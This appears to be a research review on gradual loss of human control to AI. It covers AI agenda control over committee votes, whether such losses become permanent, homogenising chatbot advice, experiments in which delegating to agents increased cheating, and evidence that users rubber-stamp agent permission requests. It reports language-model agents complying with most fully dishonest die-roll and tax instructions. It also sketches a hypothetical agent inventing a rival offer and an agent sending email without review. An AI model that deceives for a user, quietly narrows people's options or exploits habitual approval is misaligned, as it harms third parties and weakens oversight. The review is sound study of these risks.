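One account describes three ways for people to lose control. In the first, human disenfranchisement, automation reduces the number of people involved in decisions. In the second, AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In the third, agenda control, people still vote, but AI determines which options they see.

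A council committee that decides by simple majority shows how the measures work. The table counts its minimal decisive coalitions.

| Members of the committee | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | With people only | With AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after two seats go | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
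| Two people and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

If a five-person committee that decides by majority vote abolishes two seats, people keep full control, though two of them can now decide instead of three. If it gives those two seats to AI systems instead, the people can overrule the AI systems only if all three agree. If AI takes one more seat, the two remaining people can't win without an AI vote, even when they agree. As the number of people falls from five to three to two, the number of three-person groups that can win without an AI vote falls from ten to one to none. Moon and Boudreaux want to detect this kind of acceleration.

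The counts assume that each member votes independently. If the two AI systems in the third row run on the same model and always agree, they need only one person's vote to win, while their opponents need all three. An auditor would therefore have to know which model each AI system runs on.

### Choosing the options

Agenda control is harder to notice because people can still cast every vote. Suppose the five people on the committee can fund only one project, and an AI system prepares the options. The members rank the projects as follows.

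| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Library | Buses | Clinic |
| Two | Buses | Clinic | Library |
| One | Clinic | Library | Buses |

In a vote between two projects, the library beats the buses by three to two, the buses beat the clinic by four to one, and the clinic beats the library by three to two, so no project beats both of the others. If the system puts only two projects before the committee, its choice of which one to leave out determines the result. The library wins if the system leaves out the clinic, the buses win if it leaves out the library, and the clinic wins if it leaves out the buses.

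The system can determine the outcome without being disobedient or biased. The committee may have told it to drop whichever project costs the most to run. If that is the clinic, the library wins because of the rule, even though a majority would prefer the clinic and no member meant the rule to decide the matter.

Whoever controls the order of votes can have great power, even without hiding an option. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues study an agenda setter who has no vote but can keep proposing changes to the current plan. The setter gains dictatorial power under certain patterns of preferences.

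The committee's preferences fit this pattern if the system favours the library, then the buses, then the clinic. Suppose the current plan is the clinic and there are two rounds of voting. The system first proposes the buses, which beat the clinic, and then the library, which beats the buses. Members can't easily prevent this even if they see it coming. If they reject the buses in the first round, the system will propose them again in the second, when they will beat the clinic. The first vote therefore decides whether the final plan is the library or the buses, and three of the five members prefer the library.

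Both examples depend on the circular preferences, and many real committees have a clear favourite. Even then, leaving out the favourite would change the result. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had excluded.

### When the loss becomes permanent

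Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Auditors can look for this state, but meeting the mathematical condition doesn't make it bad or permanent. An absolute monarch meets the condition, and so does a committee that must be unanimous, where the only minimal coalition is the whole committee. The end state is alarming only if the coalition leaves out most of the people it governs and they have no way to change it.

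The formula does not show that the loss of control would be permanent, but Boudreaux gives several reasons in the interview to expect it. AI systems in control would have to give power back, and might not. People might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be expensive and complicated. These reasons are plausible, though the first is nearly circular because it assumes AI is already in control.

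*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. By this standard, a country could depend on AI for nearly everything and still be in control, as long as it had working institutions that could change how the AI operated.

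RAND recommends that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who know how to do the work. It also suggests minimum numbers of people in decisive coalitions for government, military and infrastructure decisions. A minimum of three people would preserve the committee's one all-human coalition. It would not affect the shortlist, which needs a different rule, such as letting any member restore an option the system has dropped.

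Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system covers. The override rate is the hardest to interpret because it may fall either when people stop thinking or when the recommendations improve. An auditor can tell which has happened only by checking whether people still catch bad recommendations.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

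People can also give up control individually by deferring to a chatbot, without any institution handing over a decision. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno see a risk that people's decisions could become more alike, that their capacity for independent judgement could weaken, and that they could absorb values from AI without noticing.

Shared advice can make each person's decision better and the group's decision worse. Suppose each of five committee members, judging alone, has a 70% chance of picking the better of two proposals. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often than any single member:

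10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Now suppose they all follow a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the committee's falls from 84% to 80%, because nobody outvotes the chatbot when it is wrong. A committee of nine would fall further, from 90% to 80%.

The example exaggerates how independent people are, since committee members read the same newspapers and talk to each other. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would also improve both committees. But the example shows that testing whether advice helps individual users can't establish whether it helps a society. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers using the same algorithm can reduce social welfare even though it makes each of them more accurate. They also cite controlled experiments in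 which generative AI improved the quality or novelty of individuals' work but made it less varied across people.

People have always relied on experts, but a patient can question a doctor, get a second opinion and complain to a professional body. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that chatbots threaten independent judgement more. Delegation to a chatbot may be total, because the chatbot gives one answer instead of a range of options, and hard to contest, because its reasoning is opaque. They acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied how repeated reliance affects people's ability to deliberate.

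Values can pass unnoticed when advice looks like information. If a woman asks whether to move home to care for her father, an answer that begins with her career implies a view about what matters. A friend's advice carries values too, but a widely used model advises millions of people. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to studies that found consistent political and cultural leanings in such models, and to trials in which models changed people's stated positions at least as well as human persuaders did.

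Deference to AI is not bad in itself. *Who's in Charge?* argues that it disempowers someone only when it has effects such as distorting their view of reality or leading them to value judgements that aren't really their own. Somebody who accepts a correct diagnosis without checking it loses very little. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also accept that AI can give good advice to people who can't afford a professional, and may show them options they would never have considered.

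### Advice that changes its own evidence

Language models learn from what people write and do. If people follow the models' advice, later models will learn from behaviour that earlier ones have shaped. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this loop from model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they train on text that other models wrote. Developers can limit model collapse by filtering out synthetic text, keeping data from before the AI boom or paying people for new writing. Those measures don't break the loop if models have already changed how people think and behave. For example, a person may write every word of a restaurant review but have chosen the restaurant on a chatbot's advice and learned from the chatbot what to praise.

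As a hypothetical example, suppose that without advice 60% of households would choose a large phone company and 40% a small one. The adviser slightly exaggerates what it learns, so it recommends the large company 10 percentage points more often than households last chose it, up to 100%. A fixed share of households always follow the advice, and the rest keep their original preferences. Developers retrain the adviser on households' choices each year.

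| Share who follow the advice | Large company's share at first | After one year | After two years | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 60% | 65% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Four-fifths | 60% | 68% | 74.4% | 92% |

The adviser's error is the same in the second and third rows, but its effect on the market is much greater when more people follow the adviser. The table also assumes that the other households never change their minds. If they copied their neighbours, there would be no independent opinion left to measure the drift against.

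Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that the extent of such deference is still unknown. It matters because the share of people who follow advice determines whether the result is a mild distortion or a near-monopoly. Experiments on "algorithm appreciation" have found that people sometimes follow advice more closely when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Words that language models use unusually often have started to appear in podcasts, which shows that AI affects how people talk but not that it makes their decisions.

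The loop would also be weaker if people used several different models, asked in different ways or sought opposing advice. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that he writes down his own ideas before asking a model, because he expects to accept whatever it gives him.

### Votes, property and law

*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a proposed corporate form for AI, the "A-corp", against the charge that it would speed up gradual disempowerment. The paper replies that even if people defer a great deal to AI systems, they still have legal rights that those systems lack. People will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could also tax the new AI economy and share the proceeds, especially with those who lose their jobs.

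Kulveit and colleagues count voting among the controls that AI could weaken. As the committee example suggests, legislators who rely on AI to explain a problem, draft the law and predict its effects may decide little, even if they cast every vote themselves. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* similarly argues that officials who supervise AI may remain legally responsible while having little control in practice.

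People who defend the argument sometimes cite the British monarchy. The tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't set the taxes, which shows that formal power can outlast real power. However, British kings didn't lose their real power through convenient delegations that nobody noticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and his son James II lost the throne in a revolution. The example supports Jedlička's view that large transfers of power provoke conflict.

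Property offers some protection too, because people who own shares in AI companies would benefit as those companies grow. But many people own few shares or none, and the protection would be more fragile than it is now. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but in the world the second premise describes she might find no job, so she would depend entirely on the state to enforce her claims.

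*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, doubts that people were ever in control. It points out that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but this rarely harms him because societies hardly ever unite against one person. It also argues that AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude, and therefore expects "checks and balances forever", with many competing AI systems and a lot of human ownership.

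This makes a conspiracy of machines less worrying, but Kulveit and colleagues don't predict one. Competition could help push rival companies to all dismiss their staff without any agreement among them. Ordinary people may also be safe today because employers and governments need millions of people like them. If that need disappeared, they could do badly without anyone uniting against them.

*The Silent Consensus* has a better answer to the question of whether people were ever in control. It accepts that no "we" decides what happens, but points out that humans collectively are still the world's main actors and that no other species seriously competes with them for resources. People can lose that position even if nobody was ever in control.

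### The sovereignty debate of late 2026

The argument had reached the general press by December 2026. *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026), published in TIME on 1 December, warned that key decisions across global society could soon pass from people to machines. Three days later, *AI supremacy* (The Korea Times, 2026) described AI as a third centre of power beside the state and the market, a simpler version of the four-actor model. It also warned that convenience could turn into dependency, and that people who grow up with AI could mistake fluent answers for understanding.

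The Korea Times is concerned about concentrated ownership as well as dependence on AI, since a few companies and countries control the chips, data and leading models. The two problems need different remedies. Spreading ownership would not make people less dependent if they all still deferred to AI, and people who thought for themselves could still be at the mercy of whoever owned the computers. The newspaper's call for international oversight and democratic accountability mostly addresses ownership, while its call to protect minority views from algorithmic narrowing addresses dependence.

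*The Silent Consensus*, an essay from Hyperdimensional, argues against the belief that the handover is inevitable. It says many people in technology quietly assume that humans will give up their leading role, whether or not they like it, because they can't picture an alternative that would survive machines far more intelligent than people. The essay argues for human primacy on the grounds that people built the civilisation and that a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement. It rejects the usual reassurance that AI lacks genuine understanding.

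That is a good reason to keep people in charge even if machines would decide better. It also fits Jedlička's point about self-fulfilling beliefs, because a company that thinks the handover is inevitable has little reason to wait. But a company that changed its mind would still face rivals who hadn't, and the £40 contract review would still cost more than it saved. Firms and states that want to keep people in charge would need rules that also bind their competitors.

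## Whether people treat others worse when an agent acts for them

One reason Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer need people is that people can refuse orders. This is a check in ordinary life too, since someone who wants to hide income has to find an accountant willing to do it. An AI agent might never refuse, and its user might also let it do things she wouldn't do herself. If the mother tells her agent to get the cheapest contract it can, it might invent a rival's offer to push the phone company's price down, and she would profit from a lie she never asked for. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and their results conflict on whether people behave worse when they act through an agent.

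### Cheating on a die roll

The most detailed evidence that people treat others worse when an agent acts for them comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments. The experiments involved more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

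Most of the main experiments used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees a die roll on a screen, reports the number and earns as many cents as the number they report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

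In the first experiment, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had a simple program report for them, and each instructed it in a different way.

| Who reported | What the participant had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each of the ten reports | 95% |
| A program following rules | Which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
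| A program trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | A point on a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the three program groups choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever kind of program they had, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment. The effect therefore doesn't depend on forcing people to use a machine.

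The 15% figure looks worse than it is because of how the researchers scored the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people clicking at random would have been scored as honest 14% of the time. With three sets of examples, random clicking would have produced 33%. But the choices clearly weren't random, since the Max Planck Institute reports that between a third and a half of people using the dial cheated as much as possible. Even if that means a third of the dishonest people, it is 28% of everyone, twice what chance would produce. Köbis and colleagues also found the same pattern when they compared the reported numbers directly and when they changed the dial's labels. The ranking of the four methods is therefore more reliable than the exact figure for the dial.

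### Profiting without asking for a lie

Köbis and colleagues explain the ranking by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest, or having others see them that way, which leads many to turn down money they could get by cheating. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is one, report six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit only sets an aim and leaves the method of lying to the machine. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, calls this "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

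Something similar may already happen in business. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms, meant to maximise profit, that prompted drivers to relocate, which created artificial shortages and raised fares. They also describe a writing tool that turned users' vague guidance into specific, false product reviews.

This complicates the case for autonomous agents. A general goal saves the mother time because she doesn't have to specify every step, but general goals also produced the most cheating. An agent that asked her whether it could invent a rival's offer would be more tedious to use, but probably more honest.

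The explanation is plausible, but some of the results don't fit it well. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people had to write explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps writing a false rule once feels less dishonest than typing false numbers repeatedly. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other feelings, and found no clear pattern. The study is therefore good evidence that how people give instructions changes their behaviour, but little direct evidence that it does so by easing their consciences.

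In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human agent and a chatbot. They could have written "make as much money as you can" and left the rest to the agent, but by their own account only about 25% of the instructions asked for any cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the share at 40%, so some people may have played down what they wanted, but even 40% is well below the share who cheated with the dial. A dial with a setting for profit may encourage cheating by presenting it as a normal option, as well as by being vague.

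People in this study also didn't ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. At least in this task, the temptation to cheat seems to come from delegating and how people do it, not from the agent being a machine.

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let users claim they didn't know what the machine would do. They also want people to keep the option of not delegating. In the die-roll study with plain language and in a later study about tax, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

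### Agents that rarely refuse

The researchers then gave the written instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 human agents, who could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the human agents followed fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4. Many people therefore gave up money to avoid cheating for somebody else. The wording didn't cause the difference, because machines still complied with instructions written for people, and many people still refused instructions written for machines. In later tests by Köbis and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

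This difference would increase cheating even if users stayed as honest as they are now. If 20 of every 100 people asked for full cheating, human agents would carry out about 8 of those requests and GPT-4 about 19. AI agents are also cheaper and easier to find than human accomplices, so people may delegate more often. But a written instruction to a machine may leave more evidence than a private conversation with a colleague.

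In the fourth study, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time, they wanted machine agents to declare slightly less of that income than human agents, an average of 82.9% compared with 85.0%. A gap of two percentage points is small for one person but could cost a tax authority a lot. The estimate comes from 695 people, after the researchers excluded about 30% of the original sample, mostly for misunderstanding the task.

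When asked to declare no income, human agents complied in 26% of cases and machines in 61%. Both declared the full income in 35% of cases, so the humans weren't more likely to be completely honest. But the humans declared part of the income in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for the machines. Human agents in this game limited dishonesty mostly by compromising, which still left the Red Cross with some of its money.

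### Telling the machine not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues tried to make the models more honest with three short messages. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second was a statement that misreporting the die roll was dishonest, and the third prohibited it. They put each message either at the end of the user's request or in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a company gives its model.

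The flat prohibition worked best, especially at the end of the user's request. In the die-roll task, all six combinations of message and placement made GPT-4 mostly honest, but the three newer models still mostly cheated unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. Results were somewhat better in the tax game, where every message at the end of the request made the models mostly honest, except for Llama, which responded less well.

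This is hard to turn into a general safeguard. A ban on misreporting die rolls doesn't prevent invented phone offers, so a company would have to anticipate every kind of dishonesty its agent might encounter. A user who wants to cheat won't add the ban herself, so the company's software would have to add it automatically, as the researchers did.

### Fairer through an agent

There is also evidence that people behave better when they act through agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the cheating experiments alongside several in which people who programmed or chose an agent became fairer or more cooperative.

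*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments in which people divided money or negotiated, either directly or through an agent. One task was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player a share of some money, and both get nothing if that player rejects the offer. Another was the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps the rest even if the other player rejects the offer. People were fairer when they programmed an agent to act for them than when they played directly.

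But they were less fair to someone else who had an agent. In a market where everyone uses an agent, the two effects work against each other. The mother might instruct her own agent to be reasonable and still care less about the person the other agent represents.

De Melo and colleagues suggest that people become fairer because programming forces them to plan. Someone playing directly reacts to one offer at a time, while someone programming an agent has to decide how it should respond to every possible offer. An even split is an easy rule to apply consistently. If so, the effect may not depend much on the AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) notes that de Melo's team got the same results when people listed their moves in advance, without any mention of programming an agent.

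The wider evidence on bargaining is mixed. De Melo and colleagues cite a negotiation study by Grosz and colleagues in which people demanded more through an agent than in person. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that dealing with an artificial agent can change which negotiating tactics people endorse, often dramatically. People who program their agents to be fair may therefore stop doing so once they have seen how other agents behave.

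### Saving a common fund

Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied cooperation with a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it. Giving 2 units every round is a fair share, but each player would do better if the others gave more.

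Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters, and others set up their own. None could change their agent once the game started. Groups reached the target 87% of the time with ready-made agents, 87.5% with customised ones, and 66.7% when people played for themselves.

The samples are too small to prove much. The percentages come from 15, 8 and 12 groups, and the 12 groups without agents were from the team's earlier experiment. If two more of those 12 groups had reached the target, their success rate would have been 83%. For the comparison with ready-made agents, Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.36, so chance could easily explain the gap. Payoffs were more unequal in the groups with agents, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

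A larger study by some of the same researchers gave a less encouraging result. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 460 people in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of losing everything. Some participants could give 0, 2 or 4 units in each round, and others could give any whole number from 0 to 4.

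When there were three choices, groups with agents gave more than groups without them, but were no more likely to reach the target. When there were five choices, groups with agents gave about the same amount as groups without them, but reached the target only about half the time, compared with 91% for people playing directly. A person who sees the fund falling short can give more in the last few rounds. The agents followed settings their principals couldn't change during the game, so some groups gave too much and others too little.

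Terrucha and colleagues also had all participants play an unannounced second game, and let the principals change their agents' settings before it began. People whose agents had failed in the first game increased their contributions. Groups that had failed without agents gave less, though there were only seven such groups. The researchers suggest that programming an agent puts people in a "cold" state of mind, in which they deliberate instead of reacting angrily to others. Participants were apparently more willing to cooperate through agents, even though the agents often made cooperation less effective.

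Driving may be another case. Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people cooperated more when they programmed the machines in advance, because doing so made them think about long-term consequences.

### Why the results differ

The two groups of experiments ask people to do different things, so both sets of findings could be right.

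| Experiment | Who loses if a participant is selfish | What the participant specifies | Behaviour through an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll with a dial | The researchers' budget | A general goal | Much less honest |
| Die roll with rules | The researchers' budget | A report for every roll | Less honest |
| Tax game | The Red Cross | Free text | Slightly less honest with a machine than with a human agent |
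| Ultimatum and impunity games | The other player | A decision made in advance | Fairer |
| Common fund | The group, including the participant | A ready-made agent or its settings | Similar or larger contributions, with mixed success |

Cooperation in the common-fund game is partly self-interest. When a group that fails has a 90% risk of losing its remaining money, a player in that group who gives nothing expects to keep 4 of the 40 units, whereas everyone in a group that shares the cost equally keeps 20. Choosing a generous agent may therefore just be prudent. In the die-roll task, honesty only loses the participant money. The impunity game is a better comparison for that task, because a proposer loses nothing if the offer is rejected.

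Planning ahead can't be the whole explanation, because people in the die-roll experiments also instructed their programs in advance and still became less honest. Planning probably helps when the main obstacle to good behaviour is anger or fear about what other people will do. A player who has programmed an agent can't decide in the sixth round to stop contributing because somebody else has. In the die-roll task, nobody provokes the participants, so there is no anger for planning to prevent. Planning may even make cheating easier, because people decide to cheat before they see the number they will misreport.

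How explicit the instruction must be seems to matter more for honesty than for fairness. Someone setting the terms of an ultimatum offer has to choose the unfair split herself, while someone setting the dial doesn't see the individual lies. This suggests that agents should need the user's approval for any step that deceives somebody. In the phone example, the agent could mention the invented offer only if the mother approved the lie.

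People may also treat others worse when they can't picture a victim. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) compared how 1,198 people treated machine partners. People were considerably more generous and more likely to return a favour when they knew a human would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew nobody would. A phone company's agent might therefore be treated worse than its human staff would be, even though this may harm staff or customers.

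But this doesn't show how a visible victim affects people who cheat through their own agents. The Red Cross is a more sympathetic victim than a research budget, and both humans and machines complied less in the tax game. That game also involved money people had already earned, and its mention of tax may have reminded the models of the law. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the die and the dial the same and changing only who pays for the inflated reports.

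### From cents to real money

Laboratory games can show that one way of giving instructions causes more cheating than another, because the researchers assign people at random and know the true answer, but not how common cheating would be in real life. Few people would risk their job for 25 cents, but few would feel very guilty about cheating for so little. Larger sums increase the temptation, the harm and the chance of an investigation, and nobody can tell from these games which would matter most. The participants also had no reputation to protect and no lasting relationship with whoever lost money.

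The results for users should still hold as language models improve, because the agents in the first two die-roll studies were simple programs. The results for machine agents are more likely to be out of date, because Köbis and colleagues used models released in 2023 and 2024, and companies may since have trained their agents to refuse more dishonest requests. But newer models don't necessarily refuse more, since GPT-4 was the oldest model in their tests and responded best to the warnings. The tests would be easy to repeat, because the researchers already have 55 die-roll instructions and 76 tax instructions that ask for full cheating.

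A field study would cost more. Expense claims would be a good subject because people file them often and auditors can check them against receipts. A large employer could randomly divide its staff into four groups. The first would file their own claims, the second would give an agent explicit rules, the third would give an agent a general goal such as claiming everything they were owed, and the fourth would have human assistants prepare their claims. Auditors would check a random sample without knowing who had prepared each claim.

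An employer testing whether people file more false expense claims through an agent would have to count legitimate expenses as well as false ones, since an agent might raise the total simply by finding receipts that people forget. The employer would also need the written instructions, to separate lies the employee asked for from those the agent made up. The study would have to be large. If 10% of the claims people filed themselves and 12% of those filed by agents contained a false item, the employer would need about 3,800 people in each group, each filing one claim, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To test whether a visible victim matters, the employer could tell half of each group that the money came out of their own team's budget.

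## Whether people keep control of the agents they use

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing when an agent goes wrong and stopping it. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to say "no", and Köbis and colleagues don't want users to be able to claim they never knew what their agents would do. Researchers have some evidence on whether people supervise agents this closely, but most of it comes from programmers and from a single company.

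### What people want to hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress, and each participant judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area. This produced 2,601 ratings between April and July 2026. The main question was how much of the task the participant would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

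People most often answered "a lot" or "a moderate amount", each in about 26% of ratings. They answered "none" in 16.0% and "the entire amount" in 15.0%. Preferences depended on the kind of task.

| Area | Average answer (0 = none, 4 = all) | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
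| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Trust was the best predictor of delegation. Among people who were alike on everything else the researchers measured, those who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale scored about half a point higher on delegation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation.

Surprisingly, concern about privacy made no difference in this analysis. But the analysis compares people who trust the agent equally, and people who worry about their data may trust it less as a result. Adjusting for trust could therefore hide some of the effect of privacy concern.

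Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". The researchers' own count only modestly supports this conclusion. Of the 2,156 written answers they could classify, 66.2% asked the AI for help or guidance and 48.0% asked it to carry out the task, but only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. Some people may have assumed they would be able to do so, while others may not have thought about it and will get whatever control the product provides by default.

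The scenarios were hypothetical, and 62% of the participants already had a positive view of AI. But Wheeler and colleagues cite a larger study of paid work, by Shao and others, in which workers also wanted to stay involved. They most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

### Regret over an email

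People may feel differently once an agent has acted for them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students used invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
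|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the task was the agent sending the email without showing it to them first, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, in which the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked permission. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them.

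The task was to draft *and send* an email, so the agent hadn't really exceeded its instructions. One student acknowledged asking it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. People apparently see asking for something and giving final permission as separate decisions. A mother who tells her agent to switch the family to the best phone contract probably still expects to see the contract before the agent signs it.

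This study can't establish that people mind unauthorised actions more than mistakes, because the agent made few mistakes and the email that upset people most also had the lowest rating for success. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others. That seems likely, but they acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways. For instance, the assignment check had the highest stakes, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. A better test would use only the email task and randomly vary both whether the student sees a preview and whether the draft contains an error.

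### Having an override and using it

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the launch of ChatGPT, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technologists, business leaders, researchers and activists whether, by 2035, designers would make AI systems that let people easily control most decisions involving technology. Pew's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that 56% of those who replied expected that they would not, and 44% expected that they would. Pew describes this as a nonscientific canvassing of a nonrandom sample, so the percentages don't represent experts in general.

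In written comments, Robert Atkinson, president of a technology policy foundation, expected that people would be able to override automated systems in most cases. Paul Jones, a retired professor of information science, doubted that this would help much, because people can change a search engine's default settings but mostly don't. Both could be right, since people may be able to override a system but rarely do so.

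Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, is one reason people may not use the control they have over an agent. Someone may act on a bad recommendation or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Explaining an AI system's reasoning doesn't reliably help. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI system's recommendations but didn't make the decisions they reached with it more accurate. They also cite work on designs that force people to stop and think, which reduced over-reliance but made the systems less pleasant to use. Warnings can fail too. In a study by Virk and Liu, described by Pochampally and colleagues, non-programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes.

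Approval can also become routine for the more sensible reason that dangerous requests are rare. If one in every 1,000 of an agent's requests is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a user would have to read for nearly three hours to catch one bad request. She would also learn from the other 999 that "yes" is the right answer.

### What programmers approve

The best figures on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its original default mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for its work.

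The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If ten of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a careful user might refuse nine of them and 21 harmless ones. An inattentive user who refused 30 at random would usually approve all ten dangerous ones. Both would approve 97% of requests, so the override rate that Boudreaux wants to track would be the same.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

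This is strong evidence that approval can become a habit, but the exact figures may not apply to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which gave them less reason to be careful. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces approval requests, so it had an interest in showing that people handle them badly.

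By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had either switched off permission requests at some point or told Claude not to ask again about a whole class of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay attention when they have something worthwhile to decide. The user sees a plan once, in ordinary language, and can disagree with it. Many of those rejections probably concern the approach rather than safety, but reading the plan still gives the user a chance to notice something she never wanted.

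### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user).

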